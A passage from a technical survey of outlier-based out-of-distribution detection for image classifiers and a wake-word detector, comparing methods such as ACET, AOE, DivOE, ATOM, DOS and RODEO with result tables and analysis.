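where $\|u-Z\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. They searched for $u$ with 40 PGD steps of 0.0075 and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, so a pixel could reach the limit only by moving the same way at every step. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
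|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN (far) | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

A network trained on plain noise (CEDA) rejected unaltered noise perfectly but had no protection against noise altered to raise its confidence. Adding a search for such noise during training (ACET) solved that problem but did not improve results on CIFAR-100. The result closest to a near-OOD gain came from a handwritten-digit classifier tested on handwritten letters, where AUROC rose from 88.3% to 89.5% with CEDA and to 91.2% with ACET.

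Hein and colleagues also state that the outlier label is safe when the noise and the ID data can't produce the same images, since otherwise the search might end on a real ID image. With random noise the probability of this is close to zero, and their adversarial noise showed no structure resembling the ID images. The noise's distance from the ID data probably also explains why the method had no effect on CIFAR-100.

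ACET also did not remove the problem that the theorem describes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence on random images when their pixel values were multiplied by a median factor of 8.1. The classifier trained with ACET still reached that confidence, at a median factor of 45.3.

### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

In 2025, Botschen and colleagues applied the idea to outliers that look more like photographs. They generated the outliers with BigGAN, a GAN trained only on the ID data. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had proposed this source in *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models* (2022) because it removes the need to collect real outliers. Botschen and colleagues drew the generator's random inputs with a variance of 2 instead of the usual 1, so that it would produce images less typical of its training data.

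Some of those images may still show an ID class, which would make their outlier label wrong even before any perturbation. Sampling farther out should reduce this risk. The OOD detection library pytorch-ood offers 50,000 such images for CIFAR-100, with a default $\sigma$ of 50 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*). Botschen and colleagues found that detection improved slightly as the variance rose above 1, then changed little over a wide range.

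Their method, Adversarial Outlier Exposure (AOE), takes one step that lowers the energy of each outlier:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big).$$

This is FGSM with the energy in place of the classification loss and the sign reversed. The perturbed image $\hat{x}$ then replaces the original in the outlier exposure loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5. AOE perturbs every outlier this way.

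The step lowers the energy, while the loss favours equal class probabilities, which do not determine the energy. With ten classes, logits that are all 0 and logits that are all 10 both give equal probabilities, but their energies are −2.3 and −12.3. The loss can therefore fall without an outlier's energy rising, though the results below suggest that the two changes usually occur together.

Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network for ten epochs on the ID data and about 10,000 GAN outliers, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Most of the improvement came in the first three epochs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is half the range, enough to turn black into mid-grey. If they are standardised, it is about an eighth of the range, roughly the size of DROCC's changes to cat images.

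They tested the energy score on eight OOD datasets. Four are cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN scenes. The others are textures, "fooling images" made to deceive classifiers, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID data only | 86.9 | 43.7 | 81.8 | 47.5 |
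| Outlier exposure | 93.8 | 28.9 | 84.4 | 42.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 96.6 | 16.3 | 91.1 | 31.2 |
| AOE | 96.8 | 16.0 | 93.7 | 24.7 |

The third row comes from a control experiment in which Botschen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the outliers instead of the adversarial step. On CIFAR-100, AOE raised AUROC by 9.3 points over plain outlier exposure, and noise alone raised it by 6.7, or 72% of that gain. Noise also achieved 63% of the reduction in FPR95, so the gradient made a clear difference on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, noise achieved 93% of the AUROC gain and 98% of the FPR95 reduction, so the gradient made almost no difference.

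At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise is typically larger than the adversarial step. The paper defines the noise as having variance $\varepsilon$, so its standard deviation is 0.71. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, a typical noise vector has length 39, compared with 28 for the adversarial step. This difference probably does not explain the gap on CIFAR-100, since Botschen and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ and report that the adversarial step did consistently better.

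The choice of test sets is a larger concern, because two of the eight contain only noise, which gives an advantage to a detector trained on noisy outliers. Hypothetically, if its AUROC on both noise sets rose from 75% to 100%, the eight-set average would rise by 6.25 points without any improvement on photographs. Botschen and colleagues also plotted the CIFAR-100 results for each test set. All the methods did worse on sets closer to the ID data, and AOE's results varied least. The closest sets were resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images, not CIFAR-10.

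At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step already brought the outliers' energies close to those of ID images, but Botschen and colleagues say the perturbed images do not resemble ID data. AOE therefore brings outliers near the ID boundary in energy score but not in content. Whether this helps with pickup trucks depends on how much the network must change its features to reject the perturbed images. It might reject them by learning to recognise the perturbation.

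They also tried the reverse, perturbing ID images to raise their energy and training the network to keep accepting them. This made detection considerably worse, so AOE does not perturb ID images.

### Perturbing only some of the outliers

DivOE, the 2023 method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from real photographs and leaves some of them unchanged. For the CIFAR classifiers the outliers come from Tiny ImageNet. Each training batch contains 128 ID images and 128 outliers, and DivOE handles it as follows:

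1. Choose a fraction $r$ of the outliers, by default one half.
2. Perturb each chosen outlier with PGD, by default in five steps with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each step raises the outlier exposure loss $\ell_{\text{OE}}$, which makes the network's prediction less uniform.
3. Update the network on the ID images, the unchanged outliers and the perturbed outliers together.

With $m$ ID images and $n$ outliers, the loss is

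$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{ID}} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \lambda\Big[\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \ell_{\text{OE}}(x) + \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{perturbed}} \ell_{\text{OE}}(x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The search does not aim at any particular class. Zhu and colleagues found that it made the network confident in one class for some outliers, and that the class could change as they increased $\varepsilon$.

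The loss includes a separate average for each group of outliers, so with $r = 0.1$, about 13 perturbed images count as much as 115 unchanged ones. Changing $r$ changes the number of images in each group but not the group's weight. As written, the formula gives outliers twice the total weight that plain outlier exposure would with the same $\lambda$. This extra weight is unlikely to explain DivOE's gains, because a version that moved the outliers away from the ID data had an FPR95 of 27.36% on CIFAR-100, close to the 27.67% of plain outlier exposure.

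At the default limit, no pixel changes by more than 13 grey levels. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a change can hardly turn an outlier into a member of a known class. Their example pictures, perturbed with limits up to 0.15 (38 grey levels), still show their original subjects.

DivOE's average gains over plain outlier exposure were modest. On CIFAR-100, it cut FPR95 to 24.80% and raised AUROC from 91.89% to 92.91%. It lowered FPR95 from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.94% to 60.12% on ImageNet.

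On CIFAR-100, the effect varied widely between the five test sets, all of which are far-OOD. In Zhu and colleagues' per-set results, FPR95 on textures fell from 54.31% with plain outlier exposure to 33.56%, but on cropped LSUN scenes it rose from 4.84% to 12.50%. It barely changed on the other three sets, two of which already had error rates near zero. The gain on textures was larger than the whole average gain, and the loss on cropped scenes cancelled part of it.

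The same runs show how the share of perturbed outliers interacts with the size of the perturbation. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent for CIFAR-100, where plain outlier exposure had 27.29%. A dash marks the combination that Zhu and colleagues did not report.

| Share perturbed | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
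| 10% | 24.94 | 24.57 | 23.54 | 24.77 |
| 25% | – | 26.21 | 24.21 | 25.36 |
| 50% | 25.59 | 29.06 | 24.29 | 24.94 |
| 100% | 24.98 | 30.52 | 43.21 | 49.69 |

Perturbing every outlier did serious harm only when the changes were large. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, about one grey level, it still improved on plain outlier exposure. Perturbing a tenth of the outliers, rather than the default half, gave the lowest FPR95 in every column, though some margins were tiny.

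The results for separate test sets support Zhu and colleagues' view that perturbing every outlier harms detection by making the outliers less varied. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raising the share of perturbed outliers from 10% to 100% kept FPR95 between 36% and 39% on textures but increased it from 7.92% to 38.55% on the cropped scenes. Without enough ordinary outliers in training, the detector became much worse at rejecting images that it had previously rejected reliably.

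### One step or several

Zhu and colleagues also compared ways of perturbing the chosen half. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain outlier exposure) | 13.76 | 27.67 |
| Random noise | 13.19 | 26.16 |
| One gradient step | 12.71 | 25.58 |
| Two steps | 12.10 | 24.94 |
| Five steps | 11.66 | 24.80 |

Random noise produced 27% of DivOE's gain on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100, both smaller shares than in the AOE experiments with the energy score. One gradient step produced 50% of the gain on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. More steps helped up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the step size so that 3, 5, 10 or 20 steps covered about the same total distance, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 stayed between 24.41% and 25.26%, with no clear trend.

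Botschen and colleagues report the opposite for AOE, where training against PGD gave consistently worse detection than training against single-step FGSM. They do not explain why.

One possible explanation is that AOE keeps no outliers unchanged. Suppose an input is a single number $x$ with energy $x^2$, and the ID data lie around 0, where the energy is lowest. One step of 0.5 moves an outlier from 0.3 to −0.2, which lowers its energy from 0.09 to 0.04, but moves another from 0.2 to −0.3, which raises its energy from 0.04 to 0.09. PGD with the same limit and small enough steps brings both to about 0. A single long step therefore leaves outliers at a range of distances, while many short steps gather them where the detector scores inputs as most clearly ID. DivOE can tolerate this because it leaves half its outliers unchanged. In AOE, PGD would turn every outlier into a hard one, much like DivOE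 with $r = 1$. Running AOE with PGD on half of the outliers would test this conjecture.

Overshooting could also explain why AOE's AUROC, which at first rose with $\varepsilon$, levelled off and then fell slightly. Botschen and colleagues don't explain this result either. A longer step is more likely to pass the low-energy region and produce an outlier that is easy to reject. DivOE's shorter steps should overshoot less. Zhu and colleagues suggest another cause for DivOE's weaker results at large $\varepsilon$, namely that big pixel changes can destroy an image's content, leaving the outlier no more informative than before.

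### Limiting the average change

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) presents DAL, which places its limit on the whole collection of outliers instead of on each image. It trains on the worst distribution within a "Wasserstein ball" around the auxiliary outliers. The Wasserstein distance is, roughly, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into another. A limit of 1 would allow DAL to move every outlier by 1, or half of them by 2 and the rest not at all. DAL can therefore vary how many outliers it moves, while DivOE fixes the share in advance.

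Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested DAL on the OpenOOD benchmark in *AOE*. Their own method has the same abbreviation as Adversarial Outlier Exposure, but it changes the outliers' labels rather than their images. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| ID data | Near-OOD, plain outlier exposure | Near-OOD, DAL | Far-OOD, plain outlier exposure | Far-OOD, DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82 | 94.42 | 96.00 | 91.92 |
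| CIFAR-100 | 88.30 | 85.97 | 81.41 | 82.42 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 84.51 | 85.17 | 88.21 | 88.55 |

DAL did slightly better on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was better at detecting far outliers but worse at detecting near ones. Plain outlier exposure was unusually good at near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, better than at far-OOD detection, probably because the training outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though they shared no classes. When ordinary outliers already resemble the test images, moving them can make them less like those images.

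## Combining boundary outliers with a diverse outlier dataset

A diverse dataset such as ImageNet supplies outliers with many kinds of content and in many directions from the ID data, but few of them lie close to it. Boundary outliers do lie close, so they determine how tightly the detector fits the ID data, but they cover only the directions in which the search happened to move. A detector can train on both, which requires choosing how much weight to give each.

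### A loss with two weights

Several of the methods below give the network an extra output class for outliers, numbered $K+1$, and use its probability as the OOD score. If $q_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$, a loss that combines both kinds of outlier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + \lambda_{\text{div}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{diverse}}\big[-\log q_{K+1}(x')\big] + \lambda_{\text{near}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x''\sim\text{boundary}}\big[-\log q_{K+1}(x'')\big].$$

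DivOE's loss has the same structure, with equal weights and a uniform target in place of the extra class. At any input $x$, the loss is lowest when each class probability is proportional to the weighted density of the examples with that label. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs

$$q_{K+1}(x) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{div}}\,p_{\text{div}}(x) + \lambda_{\text{near}}\,p_{\text{near}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\,p_{\text{div}}(x) + \lambda_{\text{near}}\,p_{\text{near}}(x)},$$

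where $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{div}}$ and $p_{\text{near}}$ are the densities of the ID data, the diverse outliers and the boundary outliers. The table applies this formula to invented densities for three images. Each weight is 0.5 unless the column sets it to zero.

| Image | $p_{\text{in}}$ | $p_{\text{div}}$ | $p_{\text{near}}$ | Score, both weights | Score, $\lambda_{\text{near}}=0$ | Score, $\lambda_{\text{div}}=0$ |
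|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck (ID) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Pickup truck | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 72% | 9% | 71% |
| House number | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 0% |

Setting $\lambda_{\text{near}}$ to zero leaves ordinary training on a diverse outlier set. The pickup truck still scores higher than the typical truck, but both scores are low, and an imperfect network can easily fail to reproduce the difference. If $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ is zero, the detector detects the pickup truck but scores the house number as more typical of the ID data than a real truck. In practice, the training data then contains almost no images in the region around the house number, so the loss barely constrains the network's output there. DivOE came close to this setting when it perturbed every outlier, and did much worse than plain outlier exposure. Setting both weights to zero leaves an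 ordinary classifier.

A very large $\lambda_{\text{near}}$ also causes problems. At $\lambda_{\text{near}} = 5$, the typical truck's score rises to 34%, because a few boundary outliers look like typical trucks and count ten times as much.

### Choosing hard outliers from a large pool

A large, diverse dataset already contains some images close to the ID data, and the detector's own scores can be used to find them. *ATOM* introduced this kind of selection to OOD detection in 2020. Before each epoch, it draws 400,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, computes the current network's OOD score for each, and sorts them from most to least ID-like. It skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images, using PGD to perturb half of the outliers in each batch to lower their OOD score. The large pool makes the outliers diverse, while the selection and perturbation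 keep them close to the ID data.

The table separates the two sources of nearness. It gives the average FPR95 (%) over six far-OOD test sets, first on unaltered images and then on OOD images that an attacker has slightly changed to look ID.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, half perturbed | 2.65 | 51.50 | 44.31 | 70.33 |
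| Selected, none perturbed | 1.87 | 36.94 | 99.90 | 99.97 |
| Selected, half perturbed | 1.69 | 32.30 | 20.55 | 38.72 |

On unaltered images, most of the improvement came from selection, which cut the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 by 19 points, while perturbation cut it by less than 5. On CIFAR-10, perturbation made almost no difference, and the AUROC was slightly higher without it (99.28% against 99.20%). Against attacks, perturbation was necessary, and selection roughly halved the remaining errors.

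ATOM skips the hardest 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 ($q = 0.125$) and the hardest 200,000 for CIFAR-100 ($q = 0.5$). The next table shows how the average FPR95 on unaltered images depends on $q$.

| Hardest images skipped | SVHN as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 12.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
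| 75% | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

*ATOM* attributes the poor result at the top of the CIFAR-100 column to near-duplicates. The web collection contains images very similar to those in CIFAR. These look the most ID-like, and training on them as outliers teaches the detector to reject ID data. The hardest images worked best for SVHN, which fits this explanation because the collection has little that resembles SVHN's house numbers. The hardest images also worked best for all three ID datasets when the outliers came from a low-resolution copy of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates. With those outliers, the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 fell from 32.30% to 15.49%.

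The same paper proves a result about outlier selection for Gaussian ID data in $d$ dimensions and a detector that accepts everything inside a ball. Building a good detector requires locating the centre of the ID data. The pool consists mostly of obvious outliers, with a small share of points on a shell around the ID data and an equally small share of actual ID data. The obvious outliers lie outside the ball for both good and bad detectors, so they don't help distinguish them, and the hidden ID data count against the good ones. The selection method in the proof roughly estimates the centre from ID data and keeps only outliers whose distance from that estimate lies between two limits. The lower limit serves the same purpose as $q$.

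With enough auxiliary data, this selection reduces the ID data needed by a factor of $\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the gap between ID and OOD data. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = d^{1/8} \approx 3.2$, the requirement drops from the order of 1,000 examples to the order of 100.

### Hard outliers that resemble one another

In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give another reason why the hardest outliers can make poor training data: these outliers tend to be alike. The researchers sorted 300,000 web images into six clusters of similar images and picked the ones that were hardest for a CIFAR-100 network. Nearly twice as many came from one cluster as from another. They also trained one network on outliers from a single cluster and another on equal numbers from all six, and the varied set gave a much lower FPR95. This comparison is more extreme than the imbalance they measured,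 so it shows that variety matters but not how much that imbalance harms detection.

Their method, diverse outlier sampling, makes the selection within each training batch:

1. Compute the network's features for a group of candidate outliers and scale each to length 1. Without the scaling, images with long feature vectors would dominate the clustering.
2. Divide the candidates into as many clusters as the batch has ID images, here 64, using the K-means algorithm, which groups points around shared centres.
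3. From each cluster, take the one candidate with the lowest probability for the outlier class.
4. Train on the ID images and the 64 chosen outliers.

If an epoch uses all 300,000 candidates, a cluster holds about six images on average. The method therefore chooses the hardest of about six similar images, which favors hard examples much less strongly than ATOM does, and it doesn't perturb the images.

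The table compares three ways of selecting outliers for CIFAR-100 with the same kind of loss, as average FPR95 over six far-OOD sets.

| Selection | 300,000 web images | Low-resolution ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| ATOM's selection, no perturbation | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| Hardest in each cluster | 24.4 | 3.2 |

ATOM's selection did worse than random choice here, whereas *ATOM* had reported a large gain from it on the same ID dataset. The difference in pool size may explain the conflict. ATOM drew new candidates from 80 million images before every epoch, so its hard outliers kept changing. Jiang and colleagues chose 50,000 images per epoch from a fixed 300,000, so the hardest ones were probably much the same each time.

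The effect of clustering also varied widely across the six test sets in the average. With web images as outliers, clustering cut the FPR95 from 38.1% to 8.2% on resized LSUN scenes and from 42.2% to 10.3% on iSUN, another set of scenes, but raised it from 54.9% to 59.6% on Places365. None of the six sets is near-OOD.

The choice of outlier pool affected the error more than the method of selecting images from it. Random images from ImageNet gave an FPR95 of 7.6%, compared with 24.4% for the best selection of web images. Part of this gap may be an artefact of resizing. The error on the two resized scene sets fell to almost zero with every selection method, perhaps because the low-resolution ImageNet images had been resized similarly.

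In a larger test, ten ImageNet classes were the ID data and the other 990 supplied outliers. The FPR95 was 20.71% when outliers were selected by clustering, 28.48% when they were selected at random, and 52.55% with ATOM's selection. Plain outlier exposure, the simplest method, uses a different loss and reached 23.78% with random outliers, only about three points worse than clustering. With a quarter of the outlier pool, the FPR95 for clustering rose to 21.97%.

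### New outliers from mixtures

Selection cannot add anything that the pool lacks. Yao and colleagues, whose theorem says that outliers with new kinds of content cannot raise the upper bound on error, try to create such content by blending. Their method, diverseMix, averages the pixels of two outliers:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\; \hat{s}_j\alpha).$$

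They assume that a blend of two images with different content belongs to neither image's class, unless $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1. If so, the blends form a wider set than the original images, and the theorem applies to them with the same limits as before.

The shares $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{s}_j$ add up to 1, and the image that the detector currently scores as more ID-like gets the larger share. If the scaled scores differ by 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so the harder image makes up 73% of the blend on average. DiverseMix thus favours hard outliers without discarding easy ones, and it needs no gradient with respect to the pixels.

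For CIFAR-100 with ImageNet outliers, diverseMix had an average FPR95 of 8.51%, compared with 15.14% for POEM and 19.25% for energy training on unblended outliers. Blending with purely random shares gave 12.56%. Changes that leave an outlier's content intact, such as noise, missing patches and altered colours, gave between 19% and 24%, which supports the claim that new content is what helps. (These figures do not compare directly with those of Jiang and colleagues, who measured 6.9% for POEM with the same kind of network and the same outlier dataset.)

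Yao and colleagues also varied the outlier dataset. When they kept its 1,000 categories but reduced the number of images, detection stayed fairly stable. When they kept the number of images fixed but removed categories, detection got clearly worse. The first result agrees with the small loss Jiang and colleagues saw after discarding three quarters of their pool.

A test with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers includes near-OOD sets. The table gives percentages.

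| Training | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID data only (MSP) | 70.35 | 82.75 | 54.51 | 88.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 59.12 | 86.86 | 54.95 | 90.51 |
| MixOE | 68.43 | 83.42 | 50.51 | 90.62 |
| diverseMix | 59.81 | 86.36 | 48.58 | 91.35 |

DiverseMix detected far-OOD inputs better than plain outlier exposure did, but near-OOD inputs slightly worse. This is the expected result if blending spreads outliers over more directions without bringing them closer to the ID data.

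MixOE blends outliers with ID images instead of with each other and softens the labels to match, so its examples should lie between the two groups. But it achieved less than half the near-OOD improvement that plain outlier exposure did with the same 800 classes.

### Which source works best alone

Mirzaei and colleagues trained one detector on several sources of outliers in turn, including a similar blend of ImageNet with ID images. Their own source, RODEO, is meant to generate outliers that are near the ID data and varied. It looks up words close in meaning to the name of the ID class, such as "nail" for "screw", and drops any that are too close. It also adds descriptions of damage, such as "a broken screw". A diffusion model then adds a random amount of noise to an ID photograph and removes it again, while the gradient of a CLIP similarity score guides the picture towards one of these descriptions.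 Less noise preserves more of the original photograph. A final filter removes pictures that CLIP still matches with the ID class.

RODEO's gradient increases the similarity to a description and does not depend on the detector's score, so the outliers are close to the ID images in content but may be far from the detector's current boundary. PGD perturbs the ID images and the outliers, so the detector also trains on harder versions of both.

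Most of the tests treat one class as ID data and the remaining classes as outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the result on unaltered images before the slash and the result under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both ID and OOD images after it. The mean also includes results on images of clothing and industrial parts.

| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Covid-19 images | Mean of six |
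|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 40.7 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 62.7 / 23.4 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| ImageNet blended with ID images | 59.4 / 30.8 | 59.6 / 1.7 | 54.4 / 20.6 | 69.2 / 50.2 | 62.6 / 25.3 |
| DreamOOD | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 44.1 / 0.1 | 62.4 / 22.7 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 79.6 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

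RODEO had the best mean by a wide margin, but it barely beat ImageNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the two tied on unaltered images at 79.6%, and ImageNet did better under attack (64.5% against 61.3%). Like the CIFAR datasets, ImageNet consists of photographs of everyday things, so its images are already fairly near the in-distribution data. It also contains dogs, frogs, trucks and airliners, which are among the test outliers when the ID class is "cat". The large gains from generating outliers were on digits and medical images, which resemble nothing in ImageNet.

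A suitable public dataset can therefore work about as well as an elaborate generator, and generating outliers is worthwhile when no such dataset exists. The comparison does not test the combined loss, because no detector in it was trained on ImageNet and generated outliers together.

The poor result for blending is harder to explain. Mirzaei and colleagues rate each source by a single number for nearness and variety,

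$$\text{FDC} = \log\Big(1 + 10^4\,\frac{\text{density} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{FID}}\Big),$$

where FID is a distance between two collections of images. On CIFAR-10, plain ImageNet gets 3.21 and the blend gets 3.34, yet the blend's AUROC is 28 points lower.

The definitions of density and coverage suggest one reason. Density counts how often outliers fall close to ID images, and coverage is the share of ID images that have an outlier close by. Both measure how well the outliers fill the region of the ID data, not how varied their content is. An exact copy of the ID data would get the highest possible rating, since its FID is zero, but it would be useless as a set of outliers. A blend that is mostly cat may come close to this case. It gets a good rating for nearness, but training labels it an outlier even though it still shows a cat.

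Another possible reason is that blends are visibly two overlapping pictures. A network can learn to reject the overlap without learning anything about cats, and the test outliers are ordinary photographs without it. MixOE's softened labels avoid most of the labelling problem, but its near-OOD results are still weak, which makes this explanation more plausible.

In the Covid-19 test, the blend beat plain ImageNet by 6.5 points on unaltered images and 27 points under attack. The test outliers are also medical images, so ordinary photographs are very easy outliers by comparison, and mixing in part of an ID scan may at least make the network learn from the content of scans. FDC was misleading here too, since it was lower for the blend than for ImageNet (0.97 against 1.70).

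Training on outliers that are near the ID data but incorrectly labeled can also make a detector tend to rank ID inputs as more outlying than OOD inputs. Another outlier source in the comparison is a diffusion model whose training on the ID data was stopped early. Using its images as outliers gave an AUROC of 29.5% on CIFAR-10, well below the 50% expected by chance.

RODEO's results are much weaker on the standard near-OOD pair. With all of CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC was 75.6% on unaltered images and 37.8% under attack. Without adversarial training, the AUROC on unaltered images rose to 83.0%. This is still lower than plain MSP scored in Salehi and colleagues' tests, though those tests used a different network. ATD, an older method that trains on real outliers and generated features, scored 82.0% on unaltered images and 37.1% under attack.

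### Real negatives and generated ones in a wake-word detector

A voice assistant that wakes at the word "Marvin" can be trained on plenty of recordings of "Marvin", but nobody can record everything else people might say. A sample of other words provides variety but lacks words close to "Marvin". Goyal and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on "Marvin" and such a sample may learn to detect only "Mar", since few words in the sample begin that way. The assistant then also wakes at "Martha" or "marvelous".

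They extended DROCC to this problem in two versions. DROCC-OE adds the usual classification loss on real negatives to DROCC's loss on generated ones, so it is a combined loss with DROCC's $\mu$ in the role of $\lambda_{\text{near}}$. DROCC-LF also changes how the search measures the distance $D$ between an input $x$ and a negative $z$ made from it:

$$D(x,z) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j\,(z_j - x_j)^2}, \qquad w_j = \big|\partial f_\theta/\partial x_j\big|.$$

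The weight $w_j$ is large if a small change to input value $j$ changes the detector's output a lot. Suppose one value has a weight of 1 and another, which contains only noise, has a weight of 0.01. A change of 2 then counts as a distance of 2 in the first value but only 0.2 in the second. Since a negative has to be at least $r$ away from its starting point, changing noise alone can no longer move it far enough. The detector learns which values matter by separating the real negatives from the positives, so the diverse data influence where the boundary outliers lie.

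Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to accept handwritten zeros, using handwritten ones as the real negatives. The test negatives also included zeros with a random half of their pixels masked. With the threshold set to accept 3% of all negatives, an ordinary classifier accepted only 54% of genuine zeros, while DROCC-OE accepted 98.16% and DROCC-LF 99.4%. DeepSAD, which uses real negatives but generates none, accepted 90.91%.

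The generated negatives account for the gap between 54% and 98.16%. However, this test probably suits DROCC, because masking random pixels resembles the random perturbations from which the method starts its search.

The wake-word test is closer to real use. The real negatives were 34 other spoken keywords, and a speech synthesiser produced the difficult test words, such as "Mar", "Vin" and "marvelous", in several accents. At a 3% false positive rate, DROCC-LF recognised "Marvin" about 10 percentage points more often than the other detectors, and the trend was similar for "seven". Synthetic speech may differ from recordings in ways that make it easier to reject, but all the detectors had the same advantage.

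### The case for outliers far from the ID data

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, object to making outliers near the ID data. They think these outliers retain too much from their source images and lack the characteristics of real OOD data. They plotted the outliers that VOS generates and found many inside the clusters of ID features, with energies closer to those of ID images than to those of real images of house numbers.

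The method moves away from the ID data in stages. It blends each ID image with pictures of fractals, then mixes the blended images' features. It fits a single Gaussian to these mixtures, regardless of class, and samples unlikely points from it as outliers. The loss pushes the energies of the two groups apart.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.60% over five test sets, compared with 32.27% for VOS and 8.99% for DreamOOD. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 38.13%, 71.64% and 42.37%. Jung and colleagues trained ARES for 500 epochs and most of the other methods for 100. After 100 epochs, ARES had an average FPR95 of 13.51% on CIFAR-10, which is better than VOS but worse than DreamOOD.

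It is also unclear whether distance caused the improvement. The images blended with fractals keep their class labels and replace the originals when the classifier trains, so the classifier also learns from more varied ID data. When Jung and colleagues removed the blending stage but kept the later stages, which spread the outliers more widely, the FPR95 on cropped LSUN scenes rose from 6.00% to 11.25%, worse than the 8.38% of VOS.

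All five test sets are far-OOD, where distant outliers should do well, but other results favor outliers near the boundary even on far-OOD data. BOOD, which perturbs features until they just cross a class boundary, reached 10.67% on CIFAR-100 with test sets of the same names, though the sets may have been prepared differently in the two papers.

The objection applies mainly to detectors that train on near outliers alone. In a combined loss, the diverse dataset contains real images with the characteristics that Jung and colleagues find missing. But easy images alone from such a dataset are not enough. In ATOM's experiments on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 38.56% when the method skipped the hardest 75% of candidates and 26.91% when it skipped only the hardest 12.5%.

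## Whether detection of near-OOD inputs improves

Boundary outliers should help most with near-OOD inputs like the pickup truck, but most of the published averages come from tests on house numbers, textures, scenes and noise. The table sorts each method's main test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD.

| Method | ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCC | One CIFAR-10 class | The other nine classes | None |
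| VOS | CIFAR-10 | None | Six sets of house numbers, textures and scenes |
| ATOM | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | None | Six sets of the same kinds |
| DivOE | CIFAR-100 | None | Textures, cropped LSUN and three others |
| BOOD | CIFAR-100 | None | SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Textures |
| BOOD | 100 ImageNet classes | NINCO, SSB-hard | iNaturalist, Places, SUN, Textures |
| SynOOD | ImageNet | NINCO, SSB-hard | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |
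| Adversarial Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped and resized | LSUN, cropped and resized; Textures; fooling images; two kinds of noise |
| GCOS | Dog breeds, eye scans and others | Other breeds, other eye diseases and others | None in the main results |

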